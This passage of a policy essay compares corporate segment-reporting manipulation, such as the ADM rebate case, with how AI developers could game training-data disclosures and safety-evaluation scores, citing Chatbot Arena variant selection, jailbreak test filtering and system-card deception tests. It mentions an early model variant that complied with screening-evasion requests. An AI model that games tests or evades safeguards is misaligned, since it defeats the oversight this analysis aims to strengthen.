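The April draft required a developer to say something about every dataset, however small. The final act changed "each dataset" to "the datasets", which removed the unit of disclosure and lets a developer describe all of them in one sentence. A threshold like the EU's would have addressed much of the committee's worry, because a developer could have left out the small datasets while still naming the large ones.

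The act also doesn't define "data point", which could mean a token, a page or a whole book. A developer could truthfully report the same text as a trillion data points or as a few hundred million. Any rule that requires developers to report a size should specify how to measure it.

A vague rule helps a developer that wants to say little, but it also leaves a developer that wants to comply unsure what to disclose. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that the act did not specify how detailed the summary must be and that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance. xAI argued in its lawsuit, among other things, that "dataset" and "data point" were undefined. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge who refused in March to suspend the law was not persuaded, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" without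 difficulty throughout its complaint.

The judge's answer is fair, but knowing what a dataset is doesn't tell a developer how many to name. According to Popular AI, one of the judges at the November appeal hearing asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If the act had set a numerical threshold, the lawyer could have answered at least part of that question.

### Which threshold to use

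Each kind of threshold fails in a different way, and a drafter can use one to cover for another.

| Threshold | Example | How an item escapes being named |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | Any dataset over 100 billion tokens | It is small, even if it matters |
| Share of the total | 10% of revenue; 3% of public text | The total grows, or somebody splits the item |
| Share of the number of items | Top 10% of domains | The developer drops the smallest items, which shortens the list |
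| Coverage floor | Named segments must reach 75% of revenue | A few very large items fill the quota |

Suppose a developer's public text comes to 14 trillion tokens. It consists of one code collection of 3.2 trillion, 25 web snapshots of 400 billion each, a book collection of 400 billion, and 40 small datasets that add up to 400 billion. If each snapshot counts as a separate dataset, the 3% rule requires the developer to name only the code, and the other 77% of the text goes unnamed.

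Adding a 75% floor would require the named items to cover 10.5 trillion tokens. Code accounts for 3.2 trillion, so the developer must also name 19 of the 26 items that have 400 billion each. All 19 can be snapshots, which leaves out the books. Requiring the developer to name items in order of size wouldn't prevent this, because the snapshots and the books are the same size. A fixed threshold of 100 billion tokens would bring in all 26 items, though the developer could group the snapshots on one line. Only the 40 small datasets would be unnamed.

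A drafter can safely set a fixed threshold for naming datasets and keep it for several years. As datasets grow and more of them exceed 100 billion tokens, developers will at worst have to type a longer list of names. Growth is a bigger problem for the size bands, because once every model exceeds 10 trillion tokens, the top band gives readers no useful information.

For domains, a coverage floor seems better than a fixed number of names. If developers had to list domains in order of size until they reached 75% of the scraped content, a million domains following the 1/rank pattern would require about 27,000 names instead of 100,000. For data like FineWeb, the list would probably run to hundreds of thousands of names, because the content is spread across more sites. Even so, the file would be small and easy to search by computer. The limit for small companies is harder to defend, because ranking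 the domains takes the most work and these companies have to do it anyway.

None of these thresholds covers a dataset that is small but important. Stolen books or medical records could be a tiny fraction of the training data, and those are the sources that a developer at legal risk most wants to hide. Accountants address a similar problem with the profit-or-loss test, which required the home-improvement company to name Lighting because of its loss. An AI rule could likewise require a developer to name a dataset of any size if it contains health records, or if a court or regulator has already received a complaint about it. Developers would resist, since naming such a dataset could help someone sue them. But outsiders could at least check whether a dataset met these conditions, whereas a rule that covered "important" datasets would leave the decision to the developer.

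## Stop data and costs being moved into the category that shows least

Even when a rule fixes the categories, a developer can make its filing look better by moving content from one category to another. All the categories still appear, and the total is still correct. Companies can do the same in their accounts, because many costs don't belong to any one business and someone has to decide which business to assign them to.

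### Costs that belong to no segment

Suppose a company has two segments. Before head-office costs of 30, Foods earns 50 and Feeds earns 40. The company earns 60 in total however it allocates those costs. It can split them equally and report 35 for Foods and 25 for Feeds. It can charge them all to Feeds and report 50 and 10. Or it can charge neither segment, report 50 and 40, and leave the 30 in a line called "corporate and other".

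SFAS 131 allows all three, because it doesn't require a company to allocate overhead to its segments. Hurtt, Lail and MacGregor (2013), in *The Relationship Between Segment-Level Manipulations And Audit Fees*, found a separate "other" line in about 40% of the annual accounts of American companies with several segments from 2005 to 2009. This line typically includes head-office costs and segments too small to list separately, and often pensions, research and interest.

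*Classification shifting using the "corporate/other" segment* (Lail, Thomas and Winterbotham, 2014) examines that segment as a place to put expenses. Hurtt and colleagues cite it as evidence that managers transfer expenses to make the main segments look better. They use a similar measure, which averages how far each named segment's profit margin is above or below the usual margin in its industry, giving more weight to segments with more sales. If the named segments beat their industries by more than the company's overall profit would suggest, managers may have moved costs into "other".

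In 2,415 annual accounts, companies that scored higher on this measure paid their auditors more, and their audits took longer. A company at the 75th percentile paid an estimated 7% or so more than one at the 25th. Auditors apparently noticed something, although the standards at the time did not require them to check segment figures as thoroughly as they would for a separate opinion. The measure is indirect, since a company with excellent businesses and an expensive head office would also score high.

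### Where managers want the profit to appear

Suppose investors pay 20 times profit for food businesses and 10 times for feed businesses. If the company splits its head-office costs equally, they would value it at 35 × 20 + 25 × 10 = 950. If it charges all the costs to Feeds, they would value it at 50 × 20 + 10 × 10 = 1,100, although it earns the same total profit.

Haifeng You, in *Valuation-driven profit transfer among corporate segments* (2014), shows with a model that companies have this incentive even when investors are not fooled. Presumably investors expect every company to do it and discount reported profits accordingly, so a company that reported honestly would lose out. Consistent with the model, segments with relatively high valuations reported abnormally high profits, and those with low valuations reported abnormally low ones. The pattern was stronger in companies whose segments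 differed more in valuation. The same pattern could also arise if managers run their most highly valued businesses best.

The segment a manager favours can depend on whether overall results are good or poor. In Harbaugh, Maxwell and Shue (2016), *Consistent Good News and Inconsistent Bad News*, a manager wants to look skilled and can shift results between two projects. If the true results are 1.5 and 3.5, well above what outsiders expected, the manager does better to report 2 and 3 than 1 and 4. Both pairs average 2.5, but two similar good results look like skill, while one good and one mediocre result could be luck. When results are poor, the manager prefers the uneven pair because outsiders may then attribute the poor results to bad luck.

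American companies' segment profits followed this pattern and were more even in good years than in bad ones. Segment sales, which are harder to shift because companies record them before deducting costs, did not. The profits of imaginary groups that Harbaugh and colleagues assembled from single-business companies did not either. These comparisons make it less likely that profits across businesses are more even in good years whether or not companies shift costs.

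All of this evidence is statistical, and honest reporting can produce similar patterns. *A Theory of Classification* (Stecher and Penno, 2019) shows this for a related practice, labelling some costs as one-off "special items". Nobody in its model misreports, yet the patterns that researchers commonly read as manipulation still appear. Direct evidence requires seeing what managers wrote to each other.

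### The Archer-Daniels-Midland case

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM) is an American food-processing and farm-commodities group with three segments. It promoted the smallest, Nutrition, as a source of growth. From January 2020 to July 2022, it repeatedly told investors that Nutrition's profit would grow by 15 to 20% a year. Nutrition bought raw materials from the other two segments, and ADM stated in its segment note that it recorded such sales at amounts "approximating market".

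*In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), the SEC's settlement order, describes how executives responded when the Nutrition segment risked missing its forecasts. They arranged for other segments to give it rebates and price cuts that the original sales agreements did not provide for. These moved $4.7 million of profit to Nutrition in 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. Without them, Nutrition's reported profit growth would have been 17% instead of 20% in 2021, and 5% instead of 7% in 2022.

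The sums were small. The order's figures imply that Nutrition earned roughly $690 million in 2021, so that year's adjustment was about 3% of its profit, but it was enough to reach the 20% target. Two executives called the payment "risk sharing" because they thought "rebate" sounded like a gift.

Managers would normally object to giving up profit, but at ADM the 2020 and 2021 bonus plans for all eligible employees, including those in the segments that gave it up, depended partly on Nutrition's growth. A drafter should expect even less resistance inside an AI developer, where moving a dataset from one heading to another is unlikely to shrink anyone's bonus.

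ADM announced an internal investigation in January 2024, and its shares fell 24% on the next trading day. It later corrected its segment figures. In January 2026 it agreed to pay a $40 million penalty to settle the SEC's case, and two former executives also settled. ADM neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said the Department of Justice had closed its own investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ADM to Pay $40 Million to Settle SEC Accounting Fraud Probe* (2026). On the day of the settlement order, the SEC also sued Vikram Luthar, a former chief financial officer, alleging that he had directed the adjustments for 2021 and 2022.

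A rebate from one segment to another raises one profit and lowers the other by the same amount. ADM's segments therefore added up to the right total, and a reconciliation could not have revealed the transfers. The SEC had a case because ADM had stated in a note to its accounts how it priced sales between segments, and then departed from that basis. Without that statement, it would have been much harder to argue that the figures were false.

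An AI rule should therefore require each developer to publish how it assigns data to categories. A developer that counted scraped pages as "licensed" against its own published definition would then be making a false statement, not just a debatable choice.

### What reconciliation and recasting can catch

Reconciliation is best at exposing omissions. If the company in the first example leaves its head-office costs out of both segments, it must show 90 of segment profit, 30 of unallocated costs and 60 for the company. Readers can see the 30 and ask what it consists of. If the company charges the whole 30 to Feeds, the segments add up to 60 and readers see no gap, which is why Alfonso and colleagues were suspicious of companies that report none.

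Gaps between segment profit and company profit also have ordinary causes. Hollie and Yu (2012), in *Do Reconciliations Of Segment Earnings Affect Stock Prices?*, list four: managers measure segment profit differently from company profit, some segments are too small to report, and some costs and some income belong to no segment. Companies vary widely in how much of the gap they explain. Caterpillar stated in its 1998 report that its segment figures were of limited use to outsiders, and gave no details of the reconciliation.

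Hollie and Yu found that when a company earned more than its segments combined, investors underestimated how long the difference would last. The company's shares did unusually well the following year, but not in later years. Hollie and Yu found no such mispricing under SFAS 14.

Gutsche and Rif (2018), in *The Shortcomings of Segment Reporting and their Impact on Analysts’ Earnings Forecasts*, calculated the return on shareholders' money from segment figures for 991 American companies from 2009 to 2016 and compared it with the return in the main accounts. Analysts' profit forecasts had larger errors when the two returns were further apart, but this doesn't show that anybody moved costs. Some of the mismatch comes from debts and other items that segment notes don't separate properly, and complicated companies are probably harder to forecast anyway.

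Recasting keeps a segment's results comparable from year to year when a company moves products between segments. If Foods contains a line of vitamins that loses 10 and the company transfers it to Feeds, Foods' profit rises from 35 to 45 the next year without any improvement. The company must restate last year's Foods profit as 45 too, which removes the apparent growth of 29%.

Moving a cost is harder to catch than moving a business, because the segments stay the same. If a company changes how it measures segment profit, ASC 280 requires it to describe the change and its effect, but not to restate old figures. ADM could present its rebates as ordinary price changes, which did not trigger this requirement.

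### Showing what is left inside each segment

In 2023 FASB tried to make cost shifting more visible with ASU 2023-07, which requires companies to show each segment's significant expenses if the chief operating decision maker regularly receives them. According to RSM's *Expanded Reportable Segment Disclosures*, a company must also give the amount of "other segment items", which are the unlisted deductions it made to reach segment profit, and describe what they consist of.

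Suppose Feeds has sales of 200 and a profit of 25. Before the amendment, the company could publish little more than those two figures. Now it might also show costs of 120 for ingredients, 35 for wages and 20 for other items, which it describes as rent and a share of head-office costs. If the company charges all the head-office costs to Feeds the next year, other items rise from 20 to 35 and profit falls to 10. Sales, ingredients and wages are unchanged, so readers can see that Feeds did not get worse at making or selling feed.

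The amendment would have done less in ADM's case. A rebate on raw materials would appear as slightly lower ingredient costs, which would be hard to tell apart from the usual changes in farm commodity prices.

The remainder line is the most useful part for AI. A developer that names its main datasets within a category should have to publish the size of the rest and describe it. If it bought 5 trillion tokens and named datasets containing 3 trillion of them, readers would know that 2 trillion were unnamed and could compare that figure with the remainder for its next model.

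### One newspaper archive, five routes

The EU template divides training data by how the developer obtained it, and requires very different amounts of detail for each source. Suppose a developer wants 500 billion tokens of articles from 1,000 local newspapers, for a model trained on public datasets totaling 10 trillion tokens of text. The developer can get the same articles in at least five ways.

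| Route | What the developer must publish | What one newspaper learns |
|---|---|---|
| Its own crawler, or a contractor's | The largest tenth of the web domains, and when it crawled | Its own web address is on the list, if the site is big enough |
| A public archive that somebody else crawled | The archive's name, if it passes the size threshold | The developer may have used its articles, if the archive holds them |
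| A licence from publishers or their agents | A tick for licences, and the kind of content | Nothing, unless it was a party to the licence |
| A purchase from a data broker | A name if the dataset is publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually nothing |
| A model that rewrites the articles | The models that wrote the new text | Nothing about the articles |

Data is easiest to move from a developer's own crawl to an existing dataset. Common Crawl already holds many of the pages that the developer's crawler would collect. A developer that takes newspaper articles from Common Crawl doesn't have to list the newspapers' domains, even though it trains on the same text.

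The short entry for licences is reasonable, because a publisher that signed a licence already knows about it and has been able to negotiate, and so needs the public summary less. Its journalists may know nothing about the licence, but they can ask their employer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a broker's dataset, because the broker may have scraped the newspapers without asking anybody. If the broker scraped them for its own business before the developer acquired the data, it was not working on the developer's behalf, and the developer can argue that the duty to list domains does not apply.

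The Commission foresaw some of this risk for synthetic data. To prevent circumvention, its template covers synthetic data from the developer's own unreleased models as well as from models on the market. Otherwise, a developer could train a private model on any data, use it to generate training text, and report only that text. But when a model is used to rewrite articles, a reader who knows which model was used still learns little about the articles. The developer could argue that they were never training content, because it trained only on the paraphrases. A drafter should close this gap by requiring developers to report the source texts as if they had trained on them directly.

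The best remedy is to remove the incentive to move data or costs between categories. FASB cannot do this for company segments, because investors will always pay more for profits from some segments than from others. In AI, the disclosure rule itself creates the difference between categories, so the drafter can remove it by asking developers to list the domains of all web text, whoever collected it. Many web datasets record the address of each page, so a developer could compile the list from the data, or make the list a condition of buying the data.

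If some categories must still require less detail than others, perhaps to protect the terms of a licence, the developer should report content that fits two categories in the one that requires more detail. Articles that it both crawled and found in Common Crawl would then count as crawled.

### Shares that add up to 100%

The template asks for the overall size of each kind of data, in very wide bands, but not for how much came from each source category. A developer can therefore move 3 trillion tokens from one category to another without changing any figure. If developers had to report each category's share of their text, readers could see the move.

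Suppose a developer publishes the share of training data from each source for two models, each trained on 20 trillion tokens. From the first model to the second, the share from the developer's own crawl falls from 40% to 25%, and the share from data brokers rises from 10% to 25%. Either the developer bought more data, or it started counting some crawled data as purchased. Readers can tell which if the developer restates the first model's shares using the second model's definitions.

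| Source | First model, as filed | First model, recast | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own crawl | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Public datasets | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Licences | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Data brokers | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Synthetic data | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Here the recast shares match the second model's, so only the definitions changed. If the developer had really bought more data, the recast column would still show 40% and 10%. A developer can recast only if it has records of where its older models' data came from. The drafter should require those records from the start, because companies are allowed to skip recasting when it is impracticable, and a developer with poor records could always say that it was.

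A developer can lower a share by adding synthetic data. If it adds 10 trillion synthetic tokens to the second model's training data, its own crawl falls from 25% to 17% of the total, although the amount of scraped text is the same. Developers should therefore calculate shares from human-written text only and state synthetic data as a proportion of that text. The rule must also specify whether a dataset used five times counts once or five times. Counting it once is better for readers who want to know whose work the developer used.

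Readers also cannot use shares to detect a shift that the developer made before its first filing, because they have no earlier filing to compare it with. To detect such a shift, they must rely on the published definitions and on somebody checking the data against them.

### The missing total

A developer's percentages still add up to 100% if it omits, for example, a 400-billion-token collection of pirated books and calculates the shares from what remains. If a company omitted a segment, its segments' combined profit would not match its audited profit, but no outsider currently checks the total number of tokens a developer used.

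A regulator could use the training compute to check roughly how much data a developer has disclosed. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter used, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that used 1 trillion parameters per token and 10²⁶ operations in total could have processed about 17 trillion tokens. If the developer's disclosed sources came to only 12 trillion, the regulator could ask about the other 5 trillion. There might be an innocent explanation, such as training on some data several times. This check is far too crude to find the pirated books, which would be about 2% of the total.

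A reliable total would have to come from the training software's records of the data it feeds to the model, and someone independent would have to check those records. Even a reliable total would only prevent omissions. ADM's auditors had a correct total every year, but the profit was still in the wrong segment.

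## Fix the unit for evaluation results

Two developers could test the same model for the same five dangers and truthfully report refusal rates of 79% and 98%. A score depends on choices that readers usually can't see, and a rule that requires only "the result" leaves all those choices to the developer.

### The choices inside one score

Before a developer can write that its model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, it has to make at least six choices.

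| Choice | What the developer can vary | How it moves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An early checkpoint, the released model or a later update | The score may describe a model that nobody can use |
| Settings and tools | Filters on or off, how long the model reasons, whether it can search the web | A filter can hide a model that would comply |
| Question subset | A whole public test or part of it | Dropping hard questions raises the score |
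| Number of attempts | One answer to each request, or several | Refusing once is easier than refusing ten times |
| Prompt mix | Typical requests or deliberately hard ones | Nearly every model does well on typical requests |
| Categories averaged | Which dangers count, and for how much | Strong categories offset a weak one |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's version and settings can affect its test results. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several configurations of OpenAI's model before its November launch. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which within a few weeks supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

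The number of attempts matters because users can ask again. A model that complies with a dangerous request one time in ten has a 90% refusal rate if the developer asks once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is only 35% (0.9¹⁰).

OpenAI has used two different prompt mixes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated from the pattern of real conversations with an earlier model that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without its other safeguards, or about 466 violations per million outputs. For GPT-5.2, it used conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The typical mix helps readers estimate how often harm occurs, while the hard mix is better for comparing models. Comparing a score from one mix with a score from the other does not show which model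 is safer.

A developer can also change its score by filtering the questions. In another test of GPT-5.2, OpenAI took a public set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and removed those that all its models had consistently handled safely. Suppose such a test has 1,000 prompts, and every older model handles the same 600 safely. If a new model also handles those 600 safely but fails 40 of the other 400, it scores 96% on the full test and 90% on the filtered one. OpenAI's filter made its models look worse and the test more informative, and OpenAI disclosed it. A developer could just as easily raise its score by removing prompts that its models fail.

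### A weak category inside a good average

Suppose a model refuses 99%, 99%, 98% and 97% of requests about four dangers, and 60% of requests about a fifth, hacking. The average of the five rates is 90.6%. If the developer instead counts every prompt equally, and used 250 prompts for each of the first four dangers and 100 for hacking, the score is 94.8%. With 10 hacking prompts it would be 97.9%, and with 1,000 it would be 79.1%.

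Requiring equal weights for all categories would stop the number of prompts from mattering, but the developer could still change the categories. Splitting each of the four strong categories in two would raise the average from 90.6% to 94.0% without any new tests.

Requiring developers to report the worst category beside the average would expose the 60% result, unless the developer merged that category with a better one. If it combined the 100 hacking prompts with the 250 prompts that produced the 97%, the merged category's rate would be 86.4%, and readers would see that as the worst result. Both requirements therefore work only if the rule itself lists the categories.

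Readers also need the number of prompts to judge how far to trust each figure. With 100 prompts, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%. With 10 prompts, the range is about 30% to 90%.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers train several candidate versions of a model and compare them before release. If they publish the best score, it will usually be too high even when all the candidates are equally good.

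Suppose every variant would refuse 80% of requests in the long run, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of 10 variants scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 86%. The best of 27 variants scores about 2.0 above it, or about 88%. A larger test with 2,500 prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.8 points, so the best of 27 variants gains less than 2 points on average.

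If the candidates differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the developer has found a better model. Customers get that part only if the developer sells the winning candidate.

Taking the maximum does not always flatter the developer, because a high score on a dangerous capability is bad news. In *Silent Updates*, a study of whether published evaluations describe the models customers get, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the released snapshot (a fixed, saved version), but reported some results for dangerous capabilities as the maximum over several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Similarly, OpenAI ran capability tests for its August update to GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. The maximum is the cautious choice for dangerous capabilities, while the minimum is the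 cautious choice for refusal rates. A rule should specify whether to report the maximum or the minimum for each kind of test, and the developer should still have to give the released model's own score beside it.

### The case of Chatbot Arena

The best-documented example of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests.

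*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and publish a score only for the one they released. Contests sampled from January to March 2025 included 27 private variants from Meta, just before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate image leaderboard, Meta's total was 43. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories. The conference version adds that one company, evidently Meta, tested 27 variants and then made one model public, which ranked second.

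Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

How much a company gains from this practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues first simulated it by drawing variants' scores at random. In their text, testing 20 variants gains about 50 points, but in a summary in the same paper, testing only 10 gains about 100. These figures imply standard deviations among the variants of roughly 27 and 65 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers picked the spread themselves and that it measured nothing about the site. The objection is sound, and the simulation shows only that the best score rises with the number of variants.

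The live experiments are better evidence. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is true, but a company that may keep the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

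LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, or an extra win or two in every hundred contests. It added that the gain fades as new votes arrive. If the site pools all the votes, 9,000 new ones would leave a quarter of the gain, or less than 3 points. This answers the criticism about luck fairly well for Arena, but not for system cards, because a developer normally runs those tests once and publishes the result, and no later data corrects it.

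LMArena also argued that helping companies find their best model is good. In the Llama 4 case, however, Meta's entry was not the model it had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its "experimental" entry was customised to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the public version and changed its rules. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers would have believed that the results described one model.

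Private variants may bring another advantage, because their owners see the prompts visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain on the real site could be quite different.

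Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish the score of every variant and limit how many a company may test, perhaps to three at a time. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Companies may still test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. Other things have improved:

- Arena marks a score as preliminary if the company tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had first proposed this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, though it had also promised a fixed number of new votes, 2,000, which the policy no longer gives.
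- A company that wants a score before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.
- Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked.
- The version of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed a company to choose the standing instructions for its public model. The current version has dropped that sentence.

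Readers still can't tell whether a score came from the only variant a company tried or the best of 27.

### Results that developers leave out

Developers can also choose among tests. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases from six large developers in the year to October 2026 and found that they used 26 public coding benchmarks. If a model is exactly as good as its rival and each comparison is decided by chance, it will win on about 13 of the 26. Its developer could publish only five of those wins and make the model look clearly better.

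A missing result is hard to interpret, however, because it doesn't show why the developer left the test out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no score on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The best models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. Dropping it was probably reasonable, but developers also leave tests out because of cost or strategy.

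Developers can also choose the wording of the prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested models that turn text into numbers for search engines, using many plausible wordings of the instructions, and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Most published scores were above the median result, whereas about half would have been if the developers had picked a wording at random. A developer can produce this pattern without intending to mislead, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. According to *GardenBench* (2026), outsiders have also obtained lower scores than developers on some of the same benchmarks.

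These studies mostly concern ability scores, which developers use to sell models. They do not show that developers drop bad safety results, and Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers they examined published numerical safety results. But developers face the same choices when they report safety scores, and the agency cost motive is at least as strong.

### What a reader can take apart in a system card

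OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good test of how much a careful reader can learn from published results. It has separate coverage of deliberately hard prompts, users under 18 and tasks in which the model acts on its own, and it separates tests with fixed jailbreaks from those in which an attacker keeps up a conversation. For *monitorability*, meaning how easily an observer can spot misbehaviour, the card gives aggregate findings and then findings for each test environment, so a reader can see what lies behind the aggregate. Results from outside testers have their own sections.

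OpenAI's cards also report some settings separately. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed a curve of performance at different levels of reasoning effort instead of one score. Its GPT-5.2 card has separate columns for the fast and the slower-thinking model and a row for each category of forbidden content, so a reader can find each model's weakest category.

Comparisons over time are much harder. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for older models came from recent snapshots and might differ from those in earlier cards. If an older model's score moves from 95% in its own card to 93% in a later one, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the 2 points are noise. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complained that many of the measurements couldn't be compared with those in past cards because the methods had changed.

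Section headings also change. The Astra card of September 2026 has a section on "coding deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has a section on "blocker deception" in the same place, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also uses the "blocker deception" heading. Readers can't tell from the headings whether the test is new or only renamed. A required line such as "replaces the September test; not comparable" would make this clear.

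OpenAI uses a dated change log, which helps. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a model may do well on a test simply from having trained on something similar.

A model card can also leave unclear whether the tested model is the one customers use. Abraham and Bucknall found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card named the tested models as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but did not link them to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a dated snapshot that customers could call. Of the nine developers, only Anthropic identified the exact snapshot it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the tested model was the one they were using. One person scored the developers, although a second checked the evidence.

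### What the European Code and California's SB 53 leave open

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further than any American law in specifying what developers must say about an evaluation. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, agree to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each model, they send the European Commission's AI Office a report with the relevant evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They also describe how they ran and scored the tests, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions and settings.

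These duties require developers to explain most of the choices behind a score, but developers still pick the tests, the number of prompts and the categories within each danger. The public may see little of the report, since developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Abraham and Bucknall add that the Code and similar frameworks often use terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when a developer must test again.

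California's SB 53 requires a public report but much less detail. Like New York's act, it requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to state how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines the catastrophes but doesn't say which snapshot to test, whether to switch the filters off, how many prompts to use or whether to average the results. A paragraph stating that internal tests found low risk of every kind would arguably be enough.

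One provision of SB 53 could help. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework names specific tests and the developer then reports different ones, California could argue that the developer broke its own rules. But this gives developers an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague promise is harder to break. This is another reason to put a fixed list in the law.

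### Give every score a full address

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a format that would help, drawing on a review of 52 papers about reporting evaluations and interviews with people who use the results. Each score gets a path with five levels: the family of related tests, the composite index if there is one, the individual benchmark, the *split* (a part of the benchmark, such as algebra questions) and the *metric*, or scoring rule. For example, the format identifies the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version of the test, reported by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. Readers can then tell whether two "MATH" scores measure the same thing.

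The cards also show whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. They also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

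In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for a model, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores chance, so some gaps may be noise. The disagreement is worrying mainly because no one can explain it without the missing settings.

Evaluation Cards are voluntary, and Reuel and colleagues chose not to grade developers or enforce a standard. They compile what is already public, so they can show that a published score lacks a setting but cannot reveal a run that nobody published. A drafter could make the five-level path compulsory and add the snapshot's identifier, the filters, the number of prompts and the number of attempts. An entry for one danger might then look like this:

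| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated identifier of the version on sale |
| Test | Requests for help with hacking, 500 prompts, ten attempts each |
| Refusals per attempt | 60% without filters, 97% with them |
| Prompts refused all ten times, without filters | 31% |
| Versions tested before release | 27, refusing between 52% and 66% without filters |
| Previous model on the same test | 64% without filters |

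### Five remedies and their accounting counterparts

The entry combines several remedies, and most of them resemble something that companies already do.

| Remedy | Accounting counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Results by category, with prompt counts | The segment note and its reconciliation | The parts add up to one test's average, not to a total for all tests |
| The worst category beside the mean | The profit-or-loss test, which names a small segment with a large loss | There is no natural size for a category |
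| A log of all runs | The ledger that auditors check | Nobody audits it, so a missing run leaves no gap |
| Tests named in advance | The fixed accounting year | New dangers appear that nobody had planned to test |
| The same tests for the next model | Recasting earlier years | Tests become too easy |

Prompt counts give readers a total to check category results against, which AI disclosure otherwise lacks, at least within a single test. If a developer publishes an overall rate of 94.8%, along with the rate and number of prompts for each category, any reader can recalculate the overall rate. If the developer left out the hacking category, the remaining categories would no longer produce 94.8%. It could still exclude hacking from both the categories and the overall rate, unless the rule specifically requires results for hacking.

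*A log of all runs* shows readers how many runs are behind a reported score, such as the 27 behind Meta's single score. *MERCI Cards* (2026) describes a version for organisations that deploy AI in high-stakes settings. The team writes a card for every round of testing, including those that don't lead to a release, and records the configuration, the scores and the decision that followed.

The rule also needs to define the log's unit, or the developer will merge runs. Training software may test a model automatically every few hours, and the important runs would be hard to find in a list of thousands. The rule could count every version that the developer tested as a candidate for release, and require the developer to report the number of candidates, the range of their scores and where the released version falls in that range. The developer could keep the full log and give it to the regulator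 on request.

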